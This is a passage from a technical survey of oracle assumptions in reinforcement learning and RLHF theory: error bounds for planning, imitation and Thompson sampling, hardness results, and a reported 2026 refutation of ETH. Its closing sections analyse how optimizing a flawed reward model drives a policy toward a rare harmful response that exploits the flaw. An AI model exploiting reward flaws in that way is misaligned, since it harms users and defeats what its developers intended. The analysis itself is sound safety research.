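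Suppose that the planner has estimates instead, each within ε of the best achievable value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound what the greedy policy loses:

1. The policy compares actions using discounted estimates, which are off by at most γε each. It can therefore choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γε.
2. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. After this one action, the policy continues from the next state and loses at most L more, which discounting reduces to γL.
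3. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98. This bound is 198 times the error, but 1.98 out of a possible 100 is still a useful guarantee. The online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show that the bound grows by η/(1 − γ) if the planner also chooses its actions inexactly, by up to η in each state, so an η of 0.01 would add 1.

Planners usually have to compute the estimates iteratively. *Value iteration* starts from a guess and, on each pass, replaces every state's estimate with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted estimate for the next state. If each pass introduces a new error of up to ε, later passes discount it, so the total error in the estimates is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the greedy bound gives 2γε/(1 − γ)². With the same γ and ε, the bound is 198, which guarantees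 nothing because no policy can lose more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, each pass would have to be accurate to about 0.00005.

A vacuous bound doesn't mean the method will fail. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, note that people commonly consider this one too pessimistic for practical applications. But they also construct a case that reaches it, so no proof could lower it in general. The states in their example form a line. In each state, the agent can move one step towards the start without a penalty, or stay and incur one. On every pass, the estimate for one state is too low by ε and the estimate for the next is too high by ε, and this pair of errors moves along the line as the passes continue. Eventually staying looks as good as moving in one state, and if the planner breaks the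 tie the wrong way, the agent stays there forever and incurs the penalty at every step. The penalty approaches 1.98 per step, which is how the loss can approach 198. To reach the bound in this example, the errors have to be as large as possible, in exactly the wrong places, on every pass.

Scherrer and Lesner then reduce the bound by changing what the algorithm returns. Each pass of value iteration produces a greedy policy, and people normally keep only the last one. If the agent instead cycles through the recent policies, one per step, the guarantee improves greatly with no extra planning computation.

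| What is accurate to within ε = 0.01 | Policy the agent follows | Bound on the loss | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value estimates | Greedy | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 1.98 |
| Each pass of value iteration | Last greedy policy | 2γε/(1 − γ)² | 198 |
| Each pass of value iteration | Cycle of the last 10 | 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ¹⁰)) | 20.7 |
| Each pass of value iteration | Cycle of all of them | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 1.98 |

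The 1.98 in the first row is hard to use because measuring ε, the error in the final estimates, requires the best achievable values, which the planner doesn't have. Singh and Yee suggest measuring how much the estimates change on one more exact pass. If the largest change is δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), which can be 100 times as large as δ. A measured change of 0.01 therefore again gives a bound of 198.

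A policy can fail completely and still have a small loss. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.0066 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.0066, well within the bound of 1.98.

### Errors in imitation

The first stage of RLHF trains a model to imitate demonstrations. Suppose a task has T steps, each worth up to 1 in reward, and the model departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured in situations the expert reaches. In the worst case, a single mistake puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and it gets no reward from then on. This mistake can happen at any of the T steps and forfeit up to T in reward, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. Interactive methods such as DAgger do better by letting the model act and asking the expert what to do in the situations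 the *model* reaches. If the expert could recover from any one mistake while losing only about 1 in reward, the bound falls to order Tε.

With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1. With 1,000 steps, Tε is only 1, but T²ε is 1,000, the maximum possible reward. For a long time, theorists therefore expected plain imitation to need far more demonstrations on long tasks. A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, still attributes the quadratic bound to errors that accumulate along the trajectory.

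Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised this picture. They analyze training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the expert's action and is also the standard loss for language models. Their proof looks at whole trajectories instead of single steps. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the model and the expert face the same random events, their trajectories are identical until they first disagree. The chance of any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and a disagreement costs at most R, the range of the total reward. With n demonstrations and a policy class Π that contains the expert, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

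regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

T does not appear explicitly in the bound. If the total reward is at most 1, as when a person grades only the finished work, long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones for the same Π. If every step is worth up to 1, then R = T and the regret grows in proportion to T. People had previously thought that keeping this growth linear required an interactive method.

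Even with this result, someone who knows only the per-step error ε can't guarantee a loss below order T²ε, because the loss reaches that order in an example with three states. Foster, Block and Misra bound the chance that a model trained on n demonstrations disagrees with the expert anywhere in the trajectory. Their bound is tighter than those from earlier proofs, which bounded the per-step error and multiplied it by T. It requires that the optimizer find the exact minimum of the loss, that the model use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that the expert be consistent. If the expert's choices vary at random, as people's often do, and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows as T² again, even for interactive methods.

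The bound also depends on the size of Π. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 11 billion. If each setting counts as a policy, the bound is vacuous until there are about 90 billion demonstrations, and OpenAI used about 10,000 for InstructGPT. Finer measures of complexity can give smaller figures. For policies that are linear in d features, for example, d replaces the logarithm. Still, it would be wrong to read the formula as a numerical guarantee for a large language model.

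The most fragile condition is realizability. If the best policy in Π still disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε_apx of steps, the standard bound for imitation contains the term R·T·ε_apx, so the bound depends on T again, and more demonstrations do not remove this term. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, regret did not grow with T, but the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed realizability. On a task of closing brackets in the correct order, regret did grow with length, and they attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex network.

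Later work reaches similar conclusions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitation in tasks where the learner can't observe the full state, and found that errors grew strongly with the number of steps. It suggests that the lack of a right policy in the policy class may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data. For models trained by next-token prediction, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the approximation error can grow in proportion to sequence length, and suggests that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case. For robots with continuous movements, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent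 this.

A bound can also depend on T even if T does not appear in its formula. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bounds a model's failures on a task with many steps by its error on single skills times a coverage factor. This factor compares how often each situation arises during the long task with how often it arose in training. A task of T steps visits T situations, and the training probabilities add up to 1, so the factor is at least T whenever the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. For 50 steps and a 1% error on single skills, the bound on failures is at least 50%.

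### A constant error in every round

In planning and imitation, a small enough error always gives a small loss for a fixed γ or T. This can fail for methods that explore, such as Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that relies on a posterior-sampling oracle. In each round, the oracle draws an average reward for every action, and the learner takes the action with the highest draw. With an exact oracle and standard assumptions, regret is at most of order √T.

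In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, even with just two actions, when the oracle draws from a distribution Q that stays within a fixed distance of the true posterior P. Their proof covers a family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence in both directions.

**The learner explores too much.** Suppose the data have made P almost certain that action 1 is better, but Q still assigns action 2 a 1% probability. KL(P‖Q) is then only about 0.01, however much data the learner gathers, so an oracle with this specification may keep choosing the worse action 1% of the time forever.

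**The learner explores too little.** Suppose P starts with a 91% probability that action 2 is better, when action 1 actually is. An approximation that rounds 91% up to 100% has a KL(Q‖P) of only 0.09, and a learner that uses it always takes action 2. If the rewards from action 2 carry no information about which action is better, P stays at 91%, and the same approximation is still within the permitted error in the next round. The error prevents the learner from collecting the data that would expose it. If the permitted error is smaller, this failure requires P to start out more confident in the wrong action.

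Phan and colleagues also ran simulations with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a starting belief that favored the worse action. Over 100 rounds, regret increased both when the posterior was too wide and when it was too narrow, and with the narrow posterior the learner mostly took the worse action. They note that low regret is still possible with a constant error, but not guaranteed.

A made-up example shows why this may escape notice in testing. Suppose an exact learner would have a regret of √T after T rounds, and oracle errors add a 1% chance per round of choosing an action that is worse by 0.2. The errors then add 0.002 to the regret per round on average. After 10,000 rounds they have added 20, which is hard to see next to the exact learner's 100. The two are equal after 250,000 rounds. After a million, the errors have added 2,000, compared with the exact learner's 1,000, and the ratio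 keeps growing. The last two columns of the table show the added regret if the chance of the worse action instead falls as 1/√t or 1/t in round t.

| Rounds | √T | Cost at a constant 1% | Cost at 1/√t | Cost at 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 3.8 |

Errors that shrink as 1/√t add up to order √T, so the bound keeps its original rate. The same reasoning applies to RPO, which requires its policy optimizer to be accurate to within 1/√T, since T errors of that size add up to √T.

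Losing the rate isn't always serious. An average loss of 0.002 per round would hardly matter to a news site. But the learner takes the worse action about 10,000 times in a million rounds, and if that action were dangerous rather than slightly inferior, average loss would be the wrong measure.

Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, showed how fast the error must shrink. In their example, the average reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. They corrupt the posterior for action 2 so that, after n trials of it, the oracle returns the value 2 with probability n^(−α) and otherwise samples correctly. A draw of 2 nearly always beats the draw for action 1, so the learner takes the wrong action. Since n is smaller than the number of rounds t, this happens in round t with probability at least about t^(−α), and the total regret over T rounds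 is at least of order T^(1−α) for α below 1. A constant error (α = 0) gives regret proportional to T, and α = 1/2 gives regret of order √T. Exact Thompson sampling has regret of only order log T in this setting, and keeping that rate requires an error of order 1/n or less.

Mazumdar and colleagues show that such an oracle can use a fixed amount of computation per round. They use Langevin algorithms, which produce approximate samples by taking small, noisy steps towards more plausible values. When each round starts from the previous round's sample, a fixed number of steps on a fixed amount of data is enough to restore logarithmic regret. Their proof requires log-concave distributions, which roughly means that each has a single smooth peak. A posterior over a neural network's parameters generally doesn't have that shape.

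Phan and colleagues' remedy doesn't need a more accurate oracle. The learner takes a completely random action with a small probability that falls over time, such as 1/t. It therefore tries every action infinitely often, and P eventually becomes almost certain of the best one. If the specification limits KL(Q‖P), Q must also concentrate on that action, because this divergence is large when Q puts much more probability on an action than P does. If Q keeps 1% on an action that P gives probability 10^(−100), the divergence is about 2.2, and it grows without limit as P becomes more certain. Average regret then shrinks to zero even if the permitted error is a large constant. The remedy fails if the specification limits only KL(P‖Q), which stays at 0.01 in the same situation. A report that an oracle is "accurate to within a KL divergence of 0.1" is therefore incomplete unless it states the direction.

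### Oracles that are accurate to within a factor

For some problems, such as planning the shortest delivery route, nobody knows an efficient exact algorithm, but some efficient algorithms guarantee a loss (here, the route's length) at most α times the lowest possible. This α is at least 1 and is unrelated to the exponent above. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) shows that a learner using such an algorithm as its oracle can incur far more than α times the loss of the best fixed decision.

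They consider a learner that asks the oracle in each round for the best decision on past data. There are n decisions, and the T rounds are split into phases of T/n rounds each. In the first phase, every decision has a loss of 1 per round. After that, the decisions take turns, and only one has a loss of 1 per round in each phase. An oracle with α = 2 may return exactly that decision, because its past loss is at most 2T/n and every decision already has a loss of at least T/n. A learner that follows this oracle loses 1 in every round, for a total of T, while any fixed decision loses at most 2T/n. With 100 decisions and a million rounds, the learner loses 1,000,000 and any fixed decision loses at most 20,000, so an oracle that is never off by more than a factor of 2 leaves the learner with at least 50 times the loss.

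Adding random noise to the past data, as the algorithm of Dudík and colleagues does, doesn't help much here. Their guarantee tolerates an inexact oracle because they limit its error to a fixed amount ε. An oracle with α = 2 can be off by as much as the best decision has cost so far, which in this example is at least 10,000. The failure can also occur with a standard algorithm as the oracle. Kakade and colleagues construct a similar case with the greedy algorithm for choosing the cheapest set of vendors to cover a list of tasks. With 1,000 vendors, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to find a set that costs at most about 8.5 times as much as the cheapest one, but the learner using it pays at least 25 times as much as the best fixed choice.

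Their solution is a different learner, which calls the oracle on inputs it constructs from its own previous decisions and the latest costs. They prove that its *α-regret*, which is its average cost minus α times the average cost of the best fixed decision, shrinks to zero as T grows. This learner can require a lot of computation, since the proof allows up to 4(α + 2)²T oracle calls per round, which is 640,000 for α = 2 and T = 10,000.

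The comparison is also weaker, which may be unavoidable. *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017) explains that a learner with only an approximate oracle can't efficiently compute the best fixed decision even in hindsight, so an efficient method with low ordinary regret is unlikely. How much the factor α matters depends on the loss of the best fixed decision. With α = 2, if that decision fails on 1% of rounds, the guarantee limits the learner's failures to about 2% in the long run, but if it fails on half of them, the limit is 100% and the guarantee is vacuous.

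## Checking whether the oracle can be computed

These calculations start from a figure for the oracle's error, such as ε = 0.01 or α = 2. They assume that some procedure can reach that figure in a reasonable time, but for many oracles nobody knows such a procedure. Theorists usually count an oracle call as a single step. By that count, a method can provably run in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, even if one call would take far too long in practice.

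An algorithm that implements an oracle gives an upper limit on the computation the oracle requires. A *lower bound* is a proof that every algorithm of some kind needs at least a certain amount of computation. Some lower bounds count calls to an oracle and don't depend on any unproven conjecture. Others show that a fast implementation would also solve a problem that researchers believe is hard, so they are only as reliable as that belief.

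### From fixed distributions to adversaries and games

An optimization oracle can make one learning problem easy but leave a closely related one practically impossible. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies a learner with N hypotheses and an oracle that returns, in one step, the hypothesis with the lowest loss on any list of past cases. If future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, the learner needs only about log N examples before it can use whatever the oracle returns.

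In *online learning*, an adversary chooses the cases, and the learner tries to keep its average loss close to that of the best hypothesis in hindsight. Hazan and Koren give a method that uses the oracle to reach an average regret of ε in total time of order √N/ε², ignoring logarithms, compared with order N without the oracle. They also prove that no method can do much better, because guaranteeing an average regret below 1/2 already takes time of order √N.

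With the 4^1000 policies of the SimpleNews example, log N is about 1,386 and √N is about 10^301. The oracle is much more useful to a site whose visitors come from a fixed distribution than it is against an adversary, where it is almost useless. This is roughly because the best hypothesis on past data is a good choice for the next round only if the past resembles the future, and each call returns only one of the N hypotheses. The online learner of Dudík and colleagues avoids the √N scaling by assuming additional structure in the losses.

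The same limit applies to games. Suppose two players in a zero-sum game each have N strategies and an oracle that returns the best response to any mixture of the opponent's strategies. Hazan and Koren prove that finding an approximate equilibrium still takes time of order √N. If a strategy is any text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, √N is about 10^235. So being able to train a model to beat any fixed opponent does not guarantee an efficient way to find an equilibrium. The bound covers games with arbitrary payoffs, and games with more structure can be easier.

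### Exploration can be harder than prediction

Regression is among the easiest oracles to accept, because developers fit networks to labeled data every day. Golowich and colleagues ask whether a regression oracle is enough for reinforcement learning. They study block Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees something complicated, such as a camera image, that depends on a simple hidden state, such as the room a robot is in. Each image belongs to only one room, but the robot doesn't know the function that maps images to rooms. If it knew that function, its problem would be small and easy.

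Regression here means predicting numerical labels for new images when the average label depends only on the room. Exploration means finding a set of policies that together reach every room the robot can get to. Golowich and colleagues prove that exploration can take far longer than regression if a variant of a standard cryptographic assumption about *learning parities with noise* holds. In this problem, some positions in a string of bits are secret. Each example is a random string plus one more bit, which indicates whether the string has an odd number of ones in the secret positions. This extra bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. The assumption is that the time needed to find the secret positions grows faster than any power of 1/δ.

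In this construction, an algorithm for solving parities with little noise is enough for regression, while exploration would require solving parities with a lot of noise. For any chosen power, the construction gives a family of problems in which exploration takes longer than regression by at least that power of the problem's size.

The second theorem is about a learner that already has a regression oracle and must maximize a reward. No efficient algorithm can do this for all block processes, provided that *pseudorandom permutations* exist. These are efficient ways of shuffling data that no efficient test can tell from random shuffles. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning in these processes requires regression, so regression is necessary but not sufficient. A likely reason is that nobody supplies the labels. The robot never observes which room it is in, so it has to work out what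 to predict, and the images it collects depend on the policy it has learned so far.

Golowich and colleagues also identify special cases that do reduce to regression, including single-step tasks and tasks with deterministic transitions. Text generation has deterministic transitions because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Their results are therefore more relevant to agents that explore an unfamiliar environment than to training a model to write single responses.

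### Replacing a planner with supervised learning

Sometimes a better algorithm removes the need for a strong oracle. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* does this for *low-rank* processes, in which the probability of each next state is an inner product of two vectors of d unknown features, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. It first compares the best known ways to build three oracles from supervised learning, for tasks with H steps and A actions:

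- *Policy evaluation* estimates the value of a given policy in a given model. Supervised learning must be accurate to about ε²/H.
- *Planning* finds the best policy in a given model. The required accuracy is about ε²/A^(2H), even when the training data cover the states as well as possible.
- *Constrained planning* finds the best value over all models that fit the data. It needs the same accuracy as planning, and the number of calls grows exponentially in d².

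With 10 steps, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, evaluation needs an accuracy of 0.001 and planning needs about 10^(−14). With 20 steps, planning needs about 10^(−26). These figures are for the best known constructions and don't prove that planning is hard. A lower bound for planning remains an open problem.

The paper's algorithm, Opt-AC, uses only evaluation. It fits a model to the data so far and adds a bonus to the reward wherever there is little data. Then it works backwards from the last step, at each step evaluating the policy already fixed for the later steps and picking the action with the highest estimate. It runs the resulting policy to collect more data. In the example with 10 steps, each regression must be accurate to about 4 × 10^(−9). Doubling the number of steps makes this requirement 16 times stricter, compared with a trillion times stricter for planning.

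The guarantee also assumes that the reward is known and that the true model belongs to the learner's class. The algorithm needs a sampling distribution that covers the states the best policy would visit in every model it learns, and it must be able to simulate those models. With d = 10, the guarantee needs more than 10^11 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Opt-AC doesn't contradict the finding that regression is not enough, even though block processes are low-rank, because the two results assume different things. Opt-AC fits a complete model of what the agent will observe next, which can be much harder than predicting numerical labels. Its sampling distribution also already supplies some of the coverage that exploration would have to find. Saying that an algorithm only needs supervised learning is therefore incomplete without specifying what the learner predicts and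 where the examples come from.

### Finding good responses by sampling

When a language model learns to write single responses, the main obstacle is the number of possible responses. Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of responses a method samples. They define two oracles for policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ(x, y) is a vector of d features of the response and θ is a vector of parameters that training adjusts. The *weak* oracle takes a prompt and draws a response from π_ref. The *strong* oracle also takes any θ and draws a response from π_θ. The strong oracle can be unrealistic for text, because π_θ may have no simple token-by-token form even if π_ref does. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bounds for learners with the strong oracle, and their own algorithms need only the weak one, so both results are as strong as they could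 be in this respect.

Their main quantity is the coverage coefficient C, the largest value of π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. By the formula for π_opt, this ratio equals exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β) and Z(x) is at least 1, so C ≤ exp(R_max/β).

In the informal version of the theorem, the number of sampling calls in the worst case is at least of order min{C, exp(R_max/β)}. The formal version sets R_max = 1 and replaces exp(1/β) with exp(1/(2β)). It also requires roughly d ≥ 1/β³ and does not apply to learners that request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses.

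In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. The learner can find it either by drawing about C responses from π_ref or by trying values of θ until one favors it, but the number of attempts in the second approach grows exponentially with d. The argument only counts calls, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about computational hardness. It does assume that the learner can discover a response's features only by sampling that response.

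Suppose, for example, that a prompt asks for a proof, that a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and that the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a million attempts.

| β | Upper limit on C | Proved worst-case minimum of sampling calls, up to a constant | C in the example | How often the optimal policy gives a correct proof | Regret if the learner never finds one |
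|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 148 | 21,600 | 2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 22,000 | 998,000 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^10 | 1 million | Nearly 100% | 0.72 |

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is so strong that the optimal policy rarely writes a correct proof, so a learner that never finds one does almost as well. At β = 0.05, a learner must find one to come close to the optimum, which takes about a million attempts. Lowering β therefore makes the optimal policy better at the task but harder to reach. The same arithmetic applies if the rare high-reward response exploits a flaw in the reward. In that case, a learner that falls short of the optimum may be safer than one that reaches it.

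### Two ways to explore

These results show what XPO's data bound leaves out. The simplest online version of DPO samples two responses from the current policy in each round, gets rewards for them and retrains. It doesn't seek out unfamiliar responses, so in the worst case it needs about C rewards. XPO adds an exploration bonus to the training loss and needs only d²/ε² rewards, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of C. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000.

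But the bonus makes the loss nonconvex, so gradient descent may not find its minimum. The lower bound also applies to XPO. XPO draws only two responses per round to label, so an optimizer that learns about responses by sampling them would have to make the remaining calls, about C in the worst case, inside the "arg min", where a count of rewards does not include them.

SpannerSampling needs few rewards and has a known running time. It works in two phases:

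1. It draws many pairs of responses from π_ref but requests rewards only when the two responses differ in a way that the labeled pairs don't yet cover. The number of labeled pairs stays small however many responses it draws.
2. It repeatedly fits a reward model by least squares, samples a response that the model favors, and requests a reward for it. When a response differs from a comparison response in a way that the labeled pairs don't cover, the algorithm ignores the estimated difference in reward.

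In the second phase, the algorithm samples by drawing responses from π_ref and accepting each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. For R_max = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about d²/(β · min{ε, β}) rewards, and the number of sampling calls is about C/β² times the square of the number of rewards. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 10,000 rewards and C × 10^10 calls, or about 2 × 10^14 calls if C is 21,600, as in the example. The number of calls is polynomial in C, as the theorem guarantees, but far too large to run the algorithm as written.

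The final policy also takes a lot of computation to run, because it uses the same sampler whenever it answers a prompt. With the constants in the pseudocode and 10,000 rounds in the second phase, the sampler first draws about 2,500 × C responses (54 million for C = 21,600) to estimate the normalizing constant. A developer would also have to estimate C, which the algorithm takes as an input. The constants could probably be much smaller in practice, but then the theorem would no longer cover the method.

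Foster and colleagues reduce the dependence on C with a second algorithm that explores one token at a time. Its running time depends on the largest ratio for a single token. If that ratio is 2, the ratio for a 100-token response can be as high as 2^100, or about 10^30, so the reduction can be enormous. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a particular token-by-token form, which doesn't follow from the earlier assumptions, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

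They also argue that no change to the training loss alone can match SpannerSampling. Their theorem covers *proper* algorithms, which request rewards only for responses drawn from some π_θ and can't discard any of those responses first. Any method, including XPO, that explores by minimizing a loss over θ and then sampling from the result is proper. According to the theorem, no proper algorithm can both need few rewards and run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β), which would be enough time for SpannerSampling.

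The proof turns a logic puzzle into a training problem. Each informative response corresponds to one condition in the puzzle, and θ to a proposed solution. Unless that solution satisfies many conditions, π_θ nearly always produces a blank response, which gives no information about the reward. A proper algorithm would therefore have to solve the puzzle before it could learn anything useful. SpannerSampling can instead draw thousands of responses, discard the blank ones and request labels only for the rest.

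### When a hardness assumption turns out to be false

Unlike the bound on sampling calls, this last theorem depends on an unproven assumption, a randomized version of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

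In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm, so the randomized hypothesis is also false. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof in November.

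The theorem about proper algorithms is still true as a conditional, but its condition is false, so as stated it rules out nothing. Such algorithms may still be impossible, because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The proof by Foster and colleagues also seems to need much less than they assumed. An efficient proper algorithm would apparently solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm doesn't come close to that speed. The conclusion therefore probably holds under a weaker assumption that nobody has refuted.

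Other hardness results for reinforcement learning need the same check. In 2022, Kane, Liu and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every task whose best achievable values are linear in known features, unless NP = RP. Roughly, NP = RP would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. The October result doesn't settle whether NP = RP or whether P = NP. In 2023, Liu and colleagues strengthened the bound to exponential time in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but they assumed the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the October result refuted, so their proof no longer supports the stronger bound. The results of Golowich and colleagues rest on other assumptions, which the refutation doesn't contradict.

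Researchers had limited evidence for the hypothesis in the first place. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity blog, 2016), Fortnow wrote that no one could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch discusses two similar conjectures in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The first reason he lists for believing them is that many people have looked for faster algorithms and failed, which he says is not mathematical evidence. That reason is weaker now that AI models can also search for algorithms.

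The refutation has no direct effect on what developers can compute. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, including any that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method for such problems. An asymptotically efficient algorithm for an oracle can be just as irrelevant in practice, so a developer should check its running time at the size they need.

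### Worst cases and natural problems

Lower bounds of both kinds show only that some problem in a class is hard, and the problems developers care about may be easier. Supervised learning is an example, which is why Golowich and colleagues compare exploration with regression instead of asking whether exploration is hard in absolute terms. Their comparison still relies on constructed problems and doesn't show that exploration is the bottleneck in any particular application.

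A more useful reply is to identify what makes natural problems easier and prove that this is enough. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, do this for the online problem that Hazan and Koren showed to be hard. They limit the adversary to *smooth* distributions, which give no case more than 1/σ times its probability under a known base distribution. For yes/no predictions, their algorithm calls the oracle once per round. Ignoring logarithms, its regret after T rounds is of order √(T·d/√σ), where d now measures the complexity of the hypothesis class and the number of hypotheses no longer appears in the bound.

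With d = 100 and 1/σ = 1 million, the average regret falls to about 0.1 after 10 million rounds. But if the cases are texts of 100 tokens, the base distribution is uniform, and the adversary can pick any single text, then 1/σ is about 10^470 and the bound is vacuous. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that fast algorithms cannot avoid some dependence on σ. If the base distribution is π_ref instead, 1/σ is the same kind of ratio as the coverage coefficient C, but 1/σ applies to the cases the learner faces and C to the responses it produces. In both settings, a problem becomes tractable when a distribution the learner can already sample from gives enough probability to the cases or responses that matter.

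Developers can sometimes check this. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Then Z(x) is at least p · exp(1/β), so the ratio for that prompt is at most 1/p for any β. If a model solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is at most about 1,000. Foster and colleagues cite several experiments in which pretrained models had good coverage on tasks of interest. However, C is the largest ratio over all prompts, so a high success rate on most prompts doesn't limit C. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row on some prompt, p is probably below 0.0003, but it could be 10^(−5) or 10^(−50), so developers can't tell whether finding a correct answer would take a feasible number of samples.

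## Checking the reward that the oracle optimizes

Suppose a developer has an oracle that finds the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective in a reasonable time. A theorem that assumes this oracle applies, but only to the reward the developer supplied. If a learned reward model overrates a harmful response, the oracle optimizes for the mistaken score as efficiently as it would for a correct one.

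### One mistake in a reward model

In a hypothetical example, every ordinary response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and one harmful response has a true reward of −1. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary responses 0 but scores the harmful one 1. The reference policy produces the harmful response with probability 0.0001.

This reward model would do very well in testing. Its average squared error on responses from the reference policy is 0.0004. The harmful response appears in about 1 in 5,000 pairs of these responses, so a test with 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of missing it.

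By the formula for π_opt, the exact optimum gives the harmful response a probability of

0.0001 · e^(1/β) / (0.9999 + 0.0001 · e^(1/β)).

Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the N samples.

| Method | How often it gives the harmful response |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% |
| Exact optimum at β = 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Exact optimum at β = 0.1 | 69% |
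| Exact optimum at β = 0.05 | 99.998% |

At β = 0.1, the exact optimum has zero regret on the learned objective. Best-of-10 has a regret of 0.1155, barely below the untrained reference policy's 0.1163, but it gives the harmful response nearly 700 times less often than the optimum. Getting closer to the oracle makes the policy less safe here, whether or not the model pursues reward as a goal.

Weak optimization isn't a general remedy. If the one response rated 1 were a rare correct proof, best-of-10 would miss it just as often.

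For a mistake of this size, the harmful response becomes more likely than all the others together once β falls below about 1/ln(1/p), where p is its reference probability. Here that threshold is 0.11. At β = 0.02, a harmful response with the same mistake and a reference probability of 10^(−20) would come up 98% of the time, and no test on sampled responses would have found the mistake.

### What a low test error guarantees

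A reward model can have a low error on its data distribution, yet optimizing it can produce a policy with large regret on the true reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an *error-regret mismatch* and ask which data distributions rule it out. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, a distribution is *safe* for a test error ε and a regret L if every reward model with an expected error of at most ε leads only to optimal policies with regret below L.

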